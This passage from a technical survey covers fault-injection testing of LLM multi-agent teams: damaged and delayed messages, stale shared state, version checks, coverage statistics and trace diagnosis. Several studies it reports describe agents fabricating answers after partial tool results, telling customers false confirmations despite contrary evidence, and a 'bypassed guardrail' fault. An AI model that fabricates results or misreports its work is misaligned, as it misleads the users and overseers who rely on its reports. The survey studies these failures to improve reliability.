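Jia and colleagues tested three existing teams of agents, each with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes programs in a fixed series of steps. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send an answer back for correction. Camel has two agents that talk to each other, and in this test they used a simulated online shop.

Routing faults did almost no damage in MetaGPT, the only one of the three in which the researchers could inject them. It kept over 93% of its successes when messages were duplicated, sent in circles or delivered to the wrong agents. Ordinary code in MetaGPT filters out duplicates and irrelevant messages before a model reads them. Such a filter cannot supply missing evidence, so this result does not contradict the heavy losses that Zhou and colleagues found.

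When the injector removed essential details from messages, Camel kept about 67% of its successes and MetaGPT more than 90%. MetaGPT's agents share a pool of all earlier messages, where they can find the missing details. This result also suggests that teams are more robust when their agents have a second source for the information in a message.

The choice of model mattered considerably in some of these tests. With false statements inserted into its messages, the MetaGPT team kept 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-5 compared the statements with the original task description, which was still in the pool. A stronger model can evidently help when the team has something to check messages against. In Zhou and colleagues' Sequential layout, the agents couldn't make such a check because the evidence had been lost.

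GPT-5, the stronger model, did far worse than DeepSeek-V3 under another fault. The researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust the other agent's answers unconditionally, and then put errors into those answers. Table-Critic kept 71% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5. GPT-5 obeyed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 usually ignored it and questioned the answers. MetaGPT and Camel had no successes left under the same kind of fault. Such an instruction turns off the system's own check, so this result reflects obedience more than the ability to notice errors. It still matters to developers, who generally want agents that follow instructions closely.

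Jia and colleagues also conclude that teams with a correction loop are much more robust than linear ones. Under faulty plans, Table-Critic kept over 89% of its successes, while MetaGPT kept 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. But Table-Critic was answering questions about tables and MetaGPT was writing programs, so the difference could be due to the task, the loop or both. The researchers also ran each task only once per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

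### Damaged replies from the model

AgentChaos injects faults between an agent and its model provider, before the agent writes its message to other agents. It intercepts the provider's replies and can replace one with an error, delay it, empty it, cut it to 30% of its length, garble its characters or put it in the wrong format. The agent then bases its next message on the damaged reply. It has no intact copy, whereas a sender keeps one when faults are injected between agents.

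IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* applies each of the six faults to either the text of a reply or the tool call in it. The fault can affect one reply, every reply, a random 30% of replies, or the first three. With eight combined faults and nine that vary the position, there are 65 configurations. The repository describes a check of the traces after the run that excludes tasks in which the fault never occurred.

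The developers tested four teams on programming problems, using four models. The table gives the average drop, in percentage points, in the share of problems solved on the HumanEval benchmark.

| Team | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

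In the developers' figures, MapCoder, a pipeline that passes work from a planner to a coder to a debugger, is the least robust team by a wide margin with all four models. The order of the other teams varies, with EvoMAC the most robust with Claude and the second least robust with the other three models. The figures therefore only partly support the developers' claims that the ranking is identical for all four models and that a team's design, not the model, determines its robustness.

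A single fault early in a pipeline lowered the success rate by up to 84 percentage points, because every later step built on the error. When the fault affected every call, the differences between the designs largely disappeared. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that an extra branch stopped helping once the fault reached every route.

Truncated replies did the most harm. Agents generally noticed errors and timeouts, which look more serious, and tried again, but they can mistake a partial reply for a complete one. Garbled characters lowered performance by less than 7 points. Truncation was also the hardest fault to identify afterwards. Existing diagnostic methods recognised it in only 4.3% of cases, and developers tend to blame the model's ability instead. These results agree with those of Zhou and colleagues, even though the two groups cut text at different interfaces, in different teams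 and with different models.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides a benchmark for improving fault diagnosis, with 275 recorded runs from five systems, covering ten kinds of fault and including matching clean runs. The records contain no marks from the injector, so a diagnostic method has to find the fault from the system's behaviour. Fault injection can also test a proposed repair. *MA-Mesh* (2026) presents teams of agents that reorganise themselves after a failure, and tests them with faults that stop an agent mid-task, corrupt its output before the next agent reads it, or do both at once.

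### Delayed messages

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built llmmas-otel, a tool that can delay, drop or truncate a message as it leaves an agent, and delay or drop it on arrival. It can also disturb tool and model calls. The tool records faults in the same trace as the agents' normal activity, so a developer can compare a clean run with a faulty one to see where they diverge.

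So far, the researchers have reported results only for delays. They held up either one model call or one message by a second and calculated the amplification,

$$A = \frac{T_{\text{fault}} - T_{\text{clean}}}{d},$$

where $T_{\text{fault}}$ and $T_{\text{clean}}$ are the total running times and $d$ is the injected delay. A value of 1 means that a one-second delay makes the whole run one second longer. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition.

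In a small demonstration team, a planner calls the model once and sends its plan to a coder, which also calls the model once. Delaying that message gave an average amplification of 1.295, meaning that each second of delay lengthened the run by about 1.3 seconds. A one-second delay should add only one second in a chain this simple, so the extra 0.3 seconds probably reflects ordinary variation in how fast the model replies.

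ChatDev, a larger team with design, coding and testing phases, gave much higher values. Delaying one message by a second lengthened the run by 59.2 seconds on average, and delaying one model call lengthened it by 48.1. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small delay spreading through many later steps. That interpretation is uncertain because the median increases were only 6.6 seconds for the message and 13.9 for the model call. A few very long runs must have raised the averages, and by the median the model call delay had the larger effect. A short delay also leaves a message's text unchanged, so it is hard to see how it could add a minute unless it triggered a timeout or a retry. ChatDev's agents may have had longer conversations in some runs regardless of the delay. Comparing two sets of clean runs would show how much run times differ without any fault.

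## Outdated and conflicting shared state

An agent can also act on wrong information even when every message arrives intact. For example, it may read a file or record correctly, then keep working from what it read after another agent or a person has changed the original.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that a tool reply stays unchanged in the model's context, so the agent learns of a later change to the source data only if it reads the data again or the surrounding program notifies it.

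Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, turn this into a definition. Suppose an agent has read a resource $R$ and received the observation $o$. The observation is stale at step $j$ if it is still in the context and

$$o \neq \mathrm{read}_j(R),$$

where $\mathrm{read}_j(R)$ is what the agent would receive by reading $R$ again at that step. In their example, an agent that maintains a shop's software reads that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent wrongly answers that it does not qualify.

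A late message is different because the agent doesn't have the information when it needs it, and a false message was already wrong when the agent received it. A stale observation was both punctual and true, so no check on arrival can detect it. The check has to come when the agent uses the information. (A replayed message or an old record from a tool is outdated on arrival, so a date or version number can expose it at once.)

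State problems are common in agent software, but only some of them involve outdated information. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) sorted 944 problem reports from 21 projects. Memory and state management accounted for 14.7% of them, second only to orchestration and execution at 22.0%. Within that category, 42 reports concerned lost context and 36 concerned inconsistent state, where agents saw different versions of the same state or could not see each other's updates. Inconsistent state therefore made up about 4% of all the reports. This is a share of reported problems, not a failure rate, and it probably understates the problem because people don't report outdated answers they don't notice.

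### Two promises for one item

Suppose a shop's stock record is at version 7 and shows one item left. Agents A and B both read it, and each has a customer who wants the item. Without a check that the record is still at version 7 before each write, A writes "0 left, reserved for A's customer", and B then overwrites this with "0 left, reserved for B's customer". The agents have now promised the same item to both customers, but the count of 0 is correct, so a tester who looks only at the count will miss the error.

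A version check prevents the second write. Each agent has to send the version number it read, and the database accepts the write only if that version is still current.

1. A sends its write with the number 7. The record is at version 7, so the database accepts the write and moves the record to version 8.
2. B sends its write with the number 7. The record is now at version 8, so the database rejects the write.
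3. B reads the record again, finds nothing left and tells its customer.

This spares B's customer a false promise only if B writes to the record before replying.

Now suppose the program around B fetches the latest version number just before each write. B's context still holds the old copy, which shows one item left, but B's write carries the number 8. That matches the database's current version, so the database accepts the write and B's reservation replaces A's. The check can't detect the error because the version number doesn't show which copy the model used.

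A model can also cause this fault by giving the wrong version number. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, collected 3,456 proposals from three small models for operations such as deleting files and granting access rights, then replayed them while changing the records involved. Without a check, 39.3% of the decisions led to an unsafe write. Checking the version number in the model's proposal reduced this to 4.9%. Nearly all of the remaining cases came from Phi-4-mini, which 43.7% of the time proposed a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed. No unsafe writes got through when the surrounding program, instead of the model, supplied the version number, which it recorded when the record was read.

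### Outdated information about other records

Checking only the record an agent writes to leaves out everything else the agent has read. Lyu and colleagues observed the consequences on a live Kubernetes cluster, where a faulty update had left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair the affected services. Agent B had to create a canary, which is a trial copy of a service, from one of the three, using the same software as the original.

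Agent A listed the services before the canary existed, and agent B read the software version before A repaired it. B then created the canary with the bad version, A repaired the three services on its list, and both reported success. Checking each record's version before writing to it would not have helped, because the agents wrote to different records. The canary was not yet running, so it would not have triggered an alarm until the next release sent customers to it.

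If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up with the good version. Database engineers call an outcome serializable if running the transactions one at a time, in some order, would have produced it. A tester can run the two agents in both orders and pass the simultaneous run if its result matches either one.

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that extends the version check to every record an agent has fetched. It logs the version of each record fetched and rejects the agent's write if any of those records has since changed. Khan tested this with four agents that each planned one part of a data-processing system while reading the other parts. With rejection off, 590 of 639 writes (92%) followed at least one outdated read. With it on, the server accepted 638 writes, and none followed an outdated read. The 92% rate reflects a test in which all four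 agents wrote at the same time, and Khan did not measure whether the outdated reads made the plans worse.

Checks that run only when an agent writes data cannot catch an agent that writes nothing. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), Khan tested a team in which one agent read a support ticket and passed its decision to the next agent without changing a record. Under snapshot isolation, a standard database method that validates writes, the next agent received an outdated decision in 3 of 100 sessions. The agent that answered the question about free shipping also wrote nothing, so a check on writes would have missed it too.

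### Fresh agents that did worse

Khan also injected stale data that the server could not detect. Four agents worked on 20 software tasks and all wrote to one shared record. In half the runs, one agent stopped fetching the record after step 5 and reasoned from a copy made at step 0. Its writes carried the current version number, so the check accepted them, just as the database accepted B's reservation. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether the final result was corrupted.

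Khan expected more corruption with a stale agent but found less. The judge reported corruption in 203 of 500 runs with only fresh agents (40.6%) and in 145 of 499 runs with a stale one (29.1%). The difference of 11.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 5.7 to 17.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect varied by task, and the runs with a stale agent did better on ten tasks, worse on six and equally well on four.

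Khan's explanation is that the fresh agents all read the same intermediate state and proposed overlapping changes to the same step. The stale agent was still working from the original problem, so it proposed something different, which helped the team cover more of the task. Another experiment supports the idea that sharing a single record causes problems. When the server rejected outdated writes, the agents retried until most of their contributions were in the record, and the judge found contradictions in all 90 runs. Without rejection, many contributions were lost, and the judge found contradictions in 77 of 90 runs.

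Khan then gave each agent its own record, and the judge rated all 600 runs coherent, with or without the check for outdated reads. Khan concludes that the check does no harm in this arrangement. But because every run passed, the ratings cannot show whether the check helps or harms, and Khan had not compared the judge's coherence ratings with human ratings. The explanation for the unexpected result is therefore plausible but untested.

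### Changing a file after the agent has read it

Liu, Fang and Qian avoided the need for a judge by using questions with known answers. They took 40 tasks from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and stored the documents as files. The injection then had three steps:

1. Before the run, the injector changes a fact that the answer depends on, such as a date or a name.
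2. The agent reads the file, and the altered fact enters its context.
3. The injector immediately restores the original file.

From then on, the file supported the correct answer and the agent's copy supported a wrong one. The agents could discover the change only by searching and reading files. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

| What happened after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
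|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The agent received a notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent had to view the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| The program repaired or removed the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No fault injected | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A notice helped mainly when the agent reread the file afterwards. After a notice, GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 tasks in which it reread the file and in 6 of the 22 in which it did not. Requiring the agent to view the changes worked better but used far more text, because many agents had to view them more than once.

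Concord, a program that links each passage in the context to its source file, achieved the perfect scores. When the file changes, Concord corrects small differences directly in the context. For larger ones, it removes the old passage and makes the agent reread the file. With GLM 5.2, it used about 390,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 663,000 when the agent had to view the changes.

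Getting all 40 answers right is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. Concord detected only edits made through one tool, and it does not correct plans or summaries that the agent has already written from the old text. In the stock example, it could correct the number of items in B's context but not B's earlier note that the item was available.

### Recognising an outdated memory

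Even an agent that has the new information may continue to use the old. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 invented histories of conversations between a user and an assistant. In one, the user mentions cycling to work every day and much later mentions a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped. For each history, the researchers asked three questions in separate sessions:

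- **Recognition:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Application:** can you suggest a commuting plan for this week?

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave acceptable answers at the following rates.

| | Recognition | False premise | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new statement concerns the same fact, such as where the user lives | 92% | 30% | 71% |
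| The new statement affects the old fact indirectly, as the broken leg does | 69% | 14% | 55% |

In the top row, the model recognised the outdated fact in 92% of histories but rejected the false premise in only 30%, so in at least 62% it recognised the outdated fact and still failed to reject the premise. By the same reasoning, the gap between recognition and application is smaller but at least 21%. A tester who only asks an agent whether its information is current will overestimate how safely it acts.

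Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall, and no other model scored above 32%. All the models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. The histories also require more inference than a notice that a file has changed. Still, the results may help explain why Concord's repairs worked better than notices, which leave the old text in the context.

Separate memory programs, which store facts from past conversations and retrieve them later, mostly did not help. LightMem, the best existing one, retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the false-premise questions, but the assistant still accepted the premise in 99% of those cases. When LightMem stored a new statement, it often found the old one but marked it for updating in only 3.3% of those cases. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in the 435 works it surveyed, which focused more on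 storing and retrieving information than on correcting or withdrawing it.

Chao and colleagues built a memory program called CUPMEM. When it stores a new statement, it decides which old facts the statement invalidates. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognition and false premises. On application, it scored only 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones, so marking a fact as outdated did not ensure that the assistant planned accordingly.

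### Harmless changes and the cost of coordination

A version check rejects a write after any change to the record, including harmless ones. Suppose A and B both read that five items are left, and A sells one. B can still sell another, but the version number has changed, so the check rejects B's write. A condition check would reject it only if no items were left. The database has to test the condition and subtract the item in a single step. If B wrote "4 left" from its old copy, the record would lose A's sale.

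Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on a PostgreSQL database, using 16 kinds of operation. Both stopped every unsafe write that the stated conditions covered. After harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of the writes and the condition check blocked none. The 80% is the share of those changes that altered the version number, so it depends on which changes the researchers chose. The condition check failed in all five situations that its conditions left out, such as an approval that had expired since the agent read it. The version check caught three of the five, because those changes altered the same record.

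The information an agent gets from a rejection affects what it does next. Zheng and colleagues rejected writes that had become unsafe and counted how often four small models tried again anyway.

| What the rejection contained | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
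| The condition that had failed and its current value | 1.6% |

Rejecting an agent's write also wastes more time than rejecting a database transaction. A transaction usually takes milliseconds, whereas an agent may have worked for minutes before its write fails. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten jobs in which agents competed for the same resources. Without coordination, the agents succeeded in only 13% of trials. With locks, which make other agents wait, the work was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one at a time. Discarding an agent's work after a conflict and starting again was slower than running them one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

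CoAgent notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent repairs only the steps that depended on it. In its developers' tests, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time and used 1.15 times as many tokens, while its correctness stayed within 5% of that baseline. The method relies on the agent to judge whether a change matters. One inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, misjudged this in 5% of trials.

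Programmers often avoid conflicts by giving each agent a separate copy of the code and merging the copies later. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, instead let agents share one copy and rejected an agent's edit if any file it had read had since changed. The rejection included the current text and a list of the changes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents using this method passed an average of 82.5% of tests on a programming benchmark, compared with 63.8% for agents with separate copies and 66.4% for a single agent. The agents also left comments for one another, so the improvement may not be due to the check alone. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the method again beat separate copies but scored slightly below a single agent.

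Agents can also fetch updates without waiting for a rejection. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes teams that publish each revision as a new entry in a shared log. In 80.3% of 720 agent runs, the agent later fetched a revised version of a file it had already used. Each read returned only new entries, which kept the cost of reading the log to 1.7–3.7% of the total with Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.7–17.7% with GPT-6 Astra.

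## What a fault-injection result proves

Every fault-injection result, including Concord's 40 correct answers, comes from a limited number of runs, with faults and tasks that a tester chose. Such a result can support a claim about a system in service only after someone works out which failure rates are consistent with the runs and how often the faults occur in practice.

### No failures in 300 injections

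If a system handled every applied fault correctly, its estimated coverage is 100%, which is too optimistic. A tester can instead calculate how high the failure probability could be before a perfect record became unlikely. If each injection has an independent chance $p$ of causing a failure, the chance of no failures in $n$ injections is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence:

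$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 injections without a failure, the probability of failure, given a fault of the kind injected, is below 0.99% with 95% confidence. A single failure among the 300 would have raised that limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 injections without a failure.

The limit applies only to the kinds of fault the tester injected, so 300 runs with lost messages are no evidence about how the system handles altered messages. Arlat and colleagues assume that the tester draws each combination of fault and activity at random, with the frequencies expected in service. The injections also have to be independent. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and each task gives the same result every time, the tester has only 30 independent results and the limit rises to about 10%.

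The result also depends on how long the tester observes the system. Arlat and colleagues point out that their estimate is pessimistic, because a system that handles a fault after the observation ends counts as having failed. With agents, stopping too early can also make the result too optimistic. In Li's tests, some requests took up to two hours to complete, so a tester who counted payments after one hour could miss a duplicate.

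### How often the fault occurs

To turn coverage into a failure rate, a tester also needs to know how often each fault occurs. If faults of kind $i$ occur at a rate $\lambda_i$ and the system's coverage for them is $C_i$, the failure rate is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i (1 - C_i).$$

In the booking test, the agents relied on 101 of 141 false acknowledgements. If a real booking tool returned a false acknowledgement once in 10,000 updates, about one update in 14,000 would end in a false confirmation to the customer. If it returned one in 100, the figure would be about one in 140. The injection result would be the same in both cases. Research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses fault injection in this limited role, to supply coverage factors to risk models for digital control systems in nuclear power plants.

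The mix of faults also affects overall coverage. The agents that Mazumder and Lia tested passed 92% of the tests with execution faults and 48% of those with corrupted data. If 90% of real faults were execution faults and the rest were corrupted data, overall coverage would be about 88%. With an even split, it would be 70%. A tester can inject equal numbers of each kind and weight the results by the real proportions afterwards. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) derive confidence limits for this method in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*.

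A coverage figure may no longer apply after another part of the system changes. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analyse a program whose output a second program, the checker, inspects for errors. The checker's coverage depends on the faults in both programs and on the requests they receive. Replacing the first program changes which wrong outputs reach the checker, and so can change its coverage. By the same reasoning, an agent that catches 95% of one model's mistakes may catch a much smaller share of another's, so a developer who changes the model should repeat the test.

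### How many runs a comparison needs

Because a model's results vary between attempts, one clean run and one faulty run prove very little. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of clean runs and 60% of runs with a fault. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, the number of runs needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.16 + 0.24}{0.04} \approx 78.$$

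The table shows what other numbers of runs would achieve.

| Runs in each condition | Chance of detecting the drop | Margin of error on the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | ±28 points |
| 40 | 52% | ±20 points |
| 80 | 81% | ±14 points |
| 160 | 98% | ±10 points |

With 20 runs in each condition, the tester would probably miss a fault that eliminates a quarter of the agent's successes. Measuring the drop to within 5 percentage points would take about 615 runs in each condition.

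Using the same tasks in both conditions can reduce these numbers. If the agent always solved the same 80% of tasks without the fault and the same 60% with it, about 31 matched pairs would be enough. If success were purely a matter of chance on every task, matching would not help and the tester would again need 78 pairs. Real agents fall between these extremes.

Consistency also affects the loss that Zhou and colleagues calculate, the share of clean successes that turn into failures. With the same rates of 80% and 60%, the loss would be 25% for the perfectly consistent agent and 40% for the one that succeeds purely by chance. A second set of clean runs would show which kind of agent the tester has.

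Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, so that three runs of one task did not count as three separate tasks. Mazumder and Lia replay stored tool replies, which removes variation in the tools but not in the model.

The tester also has to check that each fault changed what the agent received. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, scheduled faults in 2,100 runs. In 118 of them, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. One fault was supposed to return only part of a result, but in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, the agent received the whole reply because the injector could not shorten it, for example when it was a single row. The researchers kept all these runs in their results and report that 38% of the runs scheduled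 for a partial result ended with the agent asserting a wrong or unsupported answer. If all of those answers came from runs in which the fault changed the reply, the rate among those runs would be about 56%.

Matched clean runs don't protect against mistakes in the test environment, because the clean and fault-injected runs both contain them. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a simulated database that returned an empty list when it did not recognise a query. It also ignored misspelled field names, so an agent could receive every record and treat the results as filtered. Another flaw had hidden the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure, and they found it only by searching for ways the environment might be protecting the agent. They invalidated six pilot runs and discarded a further 45.

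### Whether the agent could have known

A coverage figure does not explain why an agent failed. An agent that trusts a false acknowledgement may never have looked at the reservation, or it may have seen that nothing had changed and ignored it. A developer can help an agent that never looks by making it look, but this will not help one that ignores what it sees. He and colleagues designed SSCBench, which dates from October 2026, to separate these cases. They record three times in each run:

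- **Fault ($T_F$):** the false reply reaches the agent.
- **Contrary evidence ($T_E$):** the agent has received enough reliable information to contradict the reply. If it never does, $T_E$ is infinite.
- **First use ($T_S$):** the agent sends a message or makes a call that depends on the fact in question, whether it has that fact right or wrong.

A related record counts as contrary evidence only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, concerns the same item and request, and is free of the injected change. Together with what the agent already knows, it must also be enough to contradict the reply. In the booking case, a lookup counts only if it comes after the suppressed update and nothing else changed the reservation in between.

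He and colleagues admitted a case only after finding a permitted series of steps by which an agent could obtain the evidence before first use. The agent could therefore always have known in time, and the three times record whether it did. The following step numbers are invented:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool falsely reports success ($T_F$) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The agent sees the unchanged reservation ($T_E$) | 9 | 11 | Never |
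| The agent tells the customer about the change ($T_S$) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Contrary evidence | Before first use | Only after | None |

If all three agents tell the customer that the flight has moved, an ordinary test records three identical failures, even though only the agent in run A had already seen that this was false.

SSCBench has 1,191 runs covering four kinds of fault, and the fault reached the agent in 1,189 of them. Three of the five model configurations attempted each case up to three times, and the other two attempted each case once. The main analysis uses only first attempts, which leaves 141 runs for the booking fault.

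| Model | Runs | Evidence before first use | Only after | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| deepseek-flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **All** | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| **Relied on the false acknowledgement** | 101 | 17 | 27 | 57 |

The agent relied on the acknowledgement in 101 runs, 44 of which contained contrary evidence. The agent received that evidence before first using the acknowledgement in 17 runs and only afterwards in the other 27. Only the 17 runs should therefore be reported as failures "despite contrary evidence".

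Every agent that had not seen the evidence in time relied on the acknowledgement, compared with 17 of the 57 (30%) that had seen it. The comparison is uncontrolled because the agent decides whether to look, and a model that looks may be more careful in other ways. Luna saw the evidence first in all 29 runs and made the mistake once, while Deepseek-flash saw it first in 25 runs and still made the mistake in at least 13. He and colleagues provide better evidence with a matched test that removed the cue to look up the reservation. The number of runs in which the agent saw the evidence before first use fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and every agent then relied on the acknowledgement.

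Deepseek-v4-pro and terra both have a 100% failure rate, but deepseek-v4-pro's runs do not show that it ignores contradictions, because it never received one. Only two of terra's runs are relevant.

The other three faults changed a value that the agent read. In one, the injector moved a return flight to an earlier date that was impossible given the outbound flight listed in the same reply. Agents accepted the date in all 149 runs. In another, the injector changed the category of a payment but left an identifier that contradicted it, and agents relied on the wrong category in 89 of 150 runs. Because the contradictory information was present in every run, these failures are strong evidence that agents overlook contradictions even within a single reply.

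The third fault changed an option on an item in a shop customer's order, such as the product variant. The agent could discover the change from the shop's product record. Agents relied on the wrong option in 15 of the 25 runs where evidence of the fault appeared before they first used the option, and in 32 of the 33 runs where the evidence appeared only afterwards.

In the booking runs, 26 of the 27 agents that received the evidence after the first mistake had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end. Of the 17 that had made the mistake despite seeing the evidence, 14 still endorsed the claim. A tester who looked only at the final message would conclude that most of the agents that received the evidence late had recovered, although the customer had already received wrong information and may have acted on it.

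### Finding the cause in a trace

He et al. had three people independently label 120 runs and a fourth settle their disagreements. This is slow, so many testers would rather have a language model read the trace. He et al. tested several automatic methods against the human labels. The two best judged reasonably well whether the agent had relied on the fault, but they found the exact step where it first did so in only about half of the runs. They also tended to mistake the presence of a fault for reliance on it. One automatic judge reported reliance in 16 of 20 runs where a fault had occurred but had not misled the agent.

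Classifications of runs are more dependable when the categories are simpler. Kaynar and colleagues first had two language models assign each run to a category of behaviour, such as a retry loop or a change of goal, and the models agreed on 67% of runs. The models agreed on 94% when the only choices were a correct answer, a fabricated answer and an honest failure.

In ordinary operation, the person reading a trace is not told whether a fault occurred, or which one. *When Agentic Executions Fail* introduced AgentChaosBench in August 2026 to test diagnosis under these conditions. Its applications include an assistant that writes database queries and a team that writes books. Each application ran the same five inputs with each fault and with no fault.

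An automatic check compared each faulty run with its matching clean run to confirm that the fault had left the expected sign, such as at least three identical calls for a loop or an output more than 1.3 times the normal size for an oversized reply. When the sign was missing, the researchers repaired the injector instead of dropping the run, because dropping it would have favoured faults that are easy to see.

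Five language models then had to choose among the ten faults and "no fault". Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, and four smaller Qwen models scored between 13.6% and 19.2%. DeepSeek identified the responsible component in 31% of runs, and both the fault and the component in 22%.

Faults that produce an error message were easy to recognise. DeepSeek listed a failed tool among its first three guesses in 24 of 25 runs, but listed a bypassed guardrail (a check that should have blocked a forbidden request) in only 1 of 25. A forged approval looks the same as a real one to a reader who doesn't know the policy.

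The poor result for loops has a different explanation, since the condensed trace given to DeepSeek listed the number of identical calls. DeepSeek still recognised loops in only 2 of 25 runs. A simple rule that counted repeated calls would probably have done better, but such methods were left for later work. The low scores therefore show how these models perform without training or examples, and don't establish how much a trace can reveal.

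Providing a clean trace of the same input helped models recognize faults that change something measurable. For Qwen3-14B, it raised recognition of oversized replies by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35 points. It did not help with bypassed guardrails, and recognition of corrupted tool output fell by 5 to 15 points across the models tested.

A clean run is an imperfect baseline, even with the same input and model settings. When the injector delayed a message between agents by 15 seconds, the measured time ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer than in the clean run, because the receiving agent's own processing time varied.

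An injected fault at least has a known cause, which real failures often lack, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found when it traced the origins of failures in existing records. In 88 runs already labeled with the step where things went wrong, the new analysis matched the labeled step in 40 and was within one step of it in 52. When it chose an earlier step, it usually did so because the agent's plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

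### How closely injected faults resemble real ones

Researchers have compared injected errors in conventional software with the errors that real bugs produce. For agents, the nearest equivalent is the mix of faults that Iannillo and colleagues derived from public discussion threads. They stress that the mix matches how often people report each kind of failure, not how often tools fail. Because people are more likely to report failures that persist and that they can reproduce, Iannillo and colleagues treat the mix as a stress test. They find its overall pattern consistent with records from 18 NASA missions, in which 61% of 520 software faults were of a kind that recurs reliably under the same conditions. Those records give some support for making persistent faults the majority, but not for making them 91% of the mix.

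The mix also leaves out truncated replies, partial results and format changes. Partial results were the most harmful fault in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues. Agents fabricated an answer in 38% of those runs, compared with 15% when the system refused permission. To test whether the reply's content caused the difference, the researchers changed only the content, keeping the tool and injection point the same. Agents fabricated an answer in 35% of runs with a misleading partial result and in 16% with a statement that the data was unavailable. An injector that returns an error where a real tool would return half a table therefore makes the agent look safer than it is.

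Kaynar and colleagues tested agents on actual files, databases and a local web server, so some of the faults were real. A refused permission came from the operating system itself, which exposed behaviour that an invented error message could not. The agents were normally barred from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted that ban, DeepSeek-V4's success on tasks with a refused permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could repair the problem. Llama 3.1 8B's success rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Letting agents change permissions could be a security problem in real use, where somebody may have refused permission for a good reason.

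Even realistic injected replies leave out much of what goes wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 42% of naturally occurring faults, the largest class, were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Injection at an interface does not reproduce these. In 34 runs, a second, unrelated fault contributed to the failure, but most injection experiments on agents introduce one fault at a time. Good coverage of single faults may therefore be a poor guide to failures with several causes.

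### Models that recognise a test

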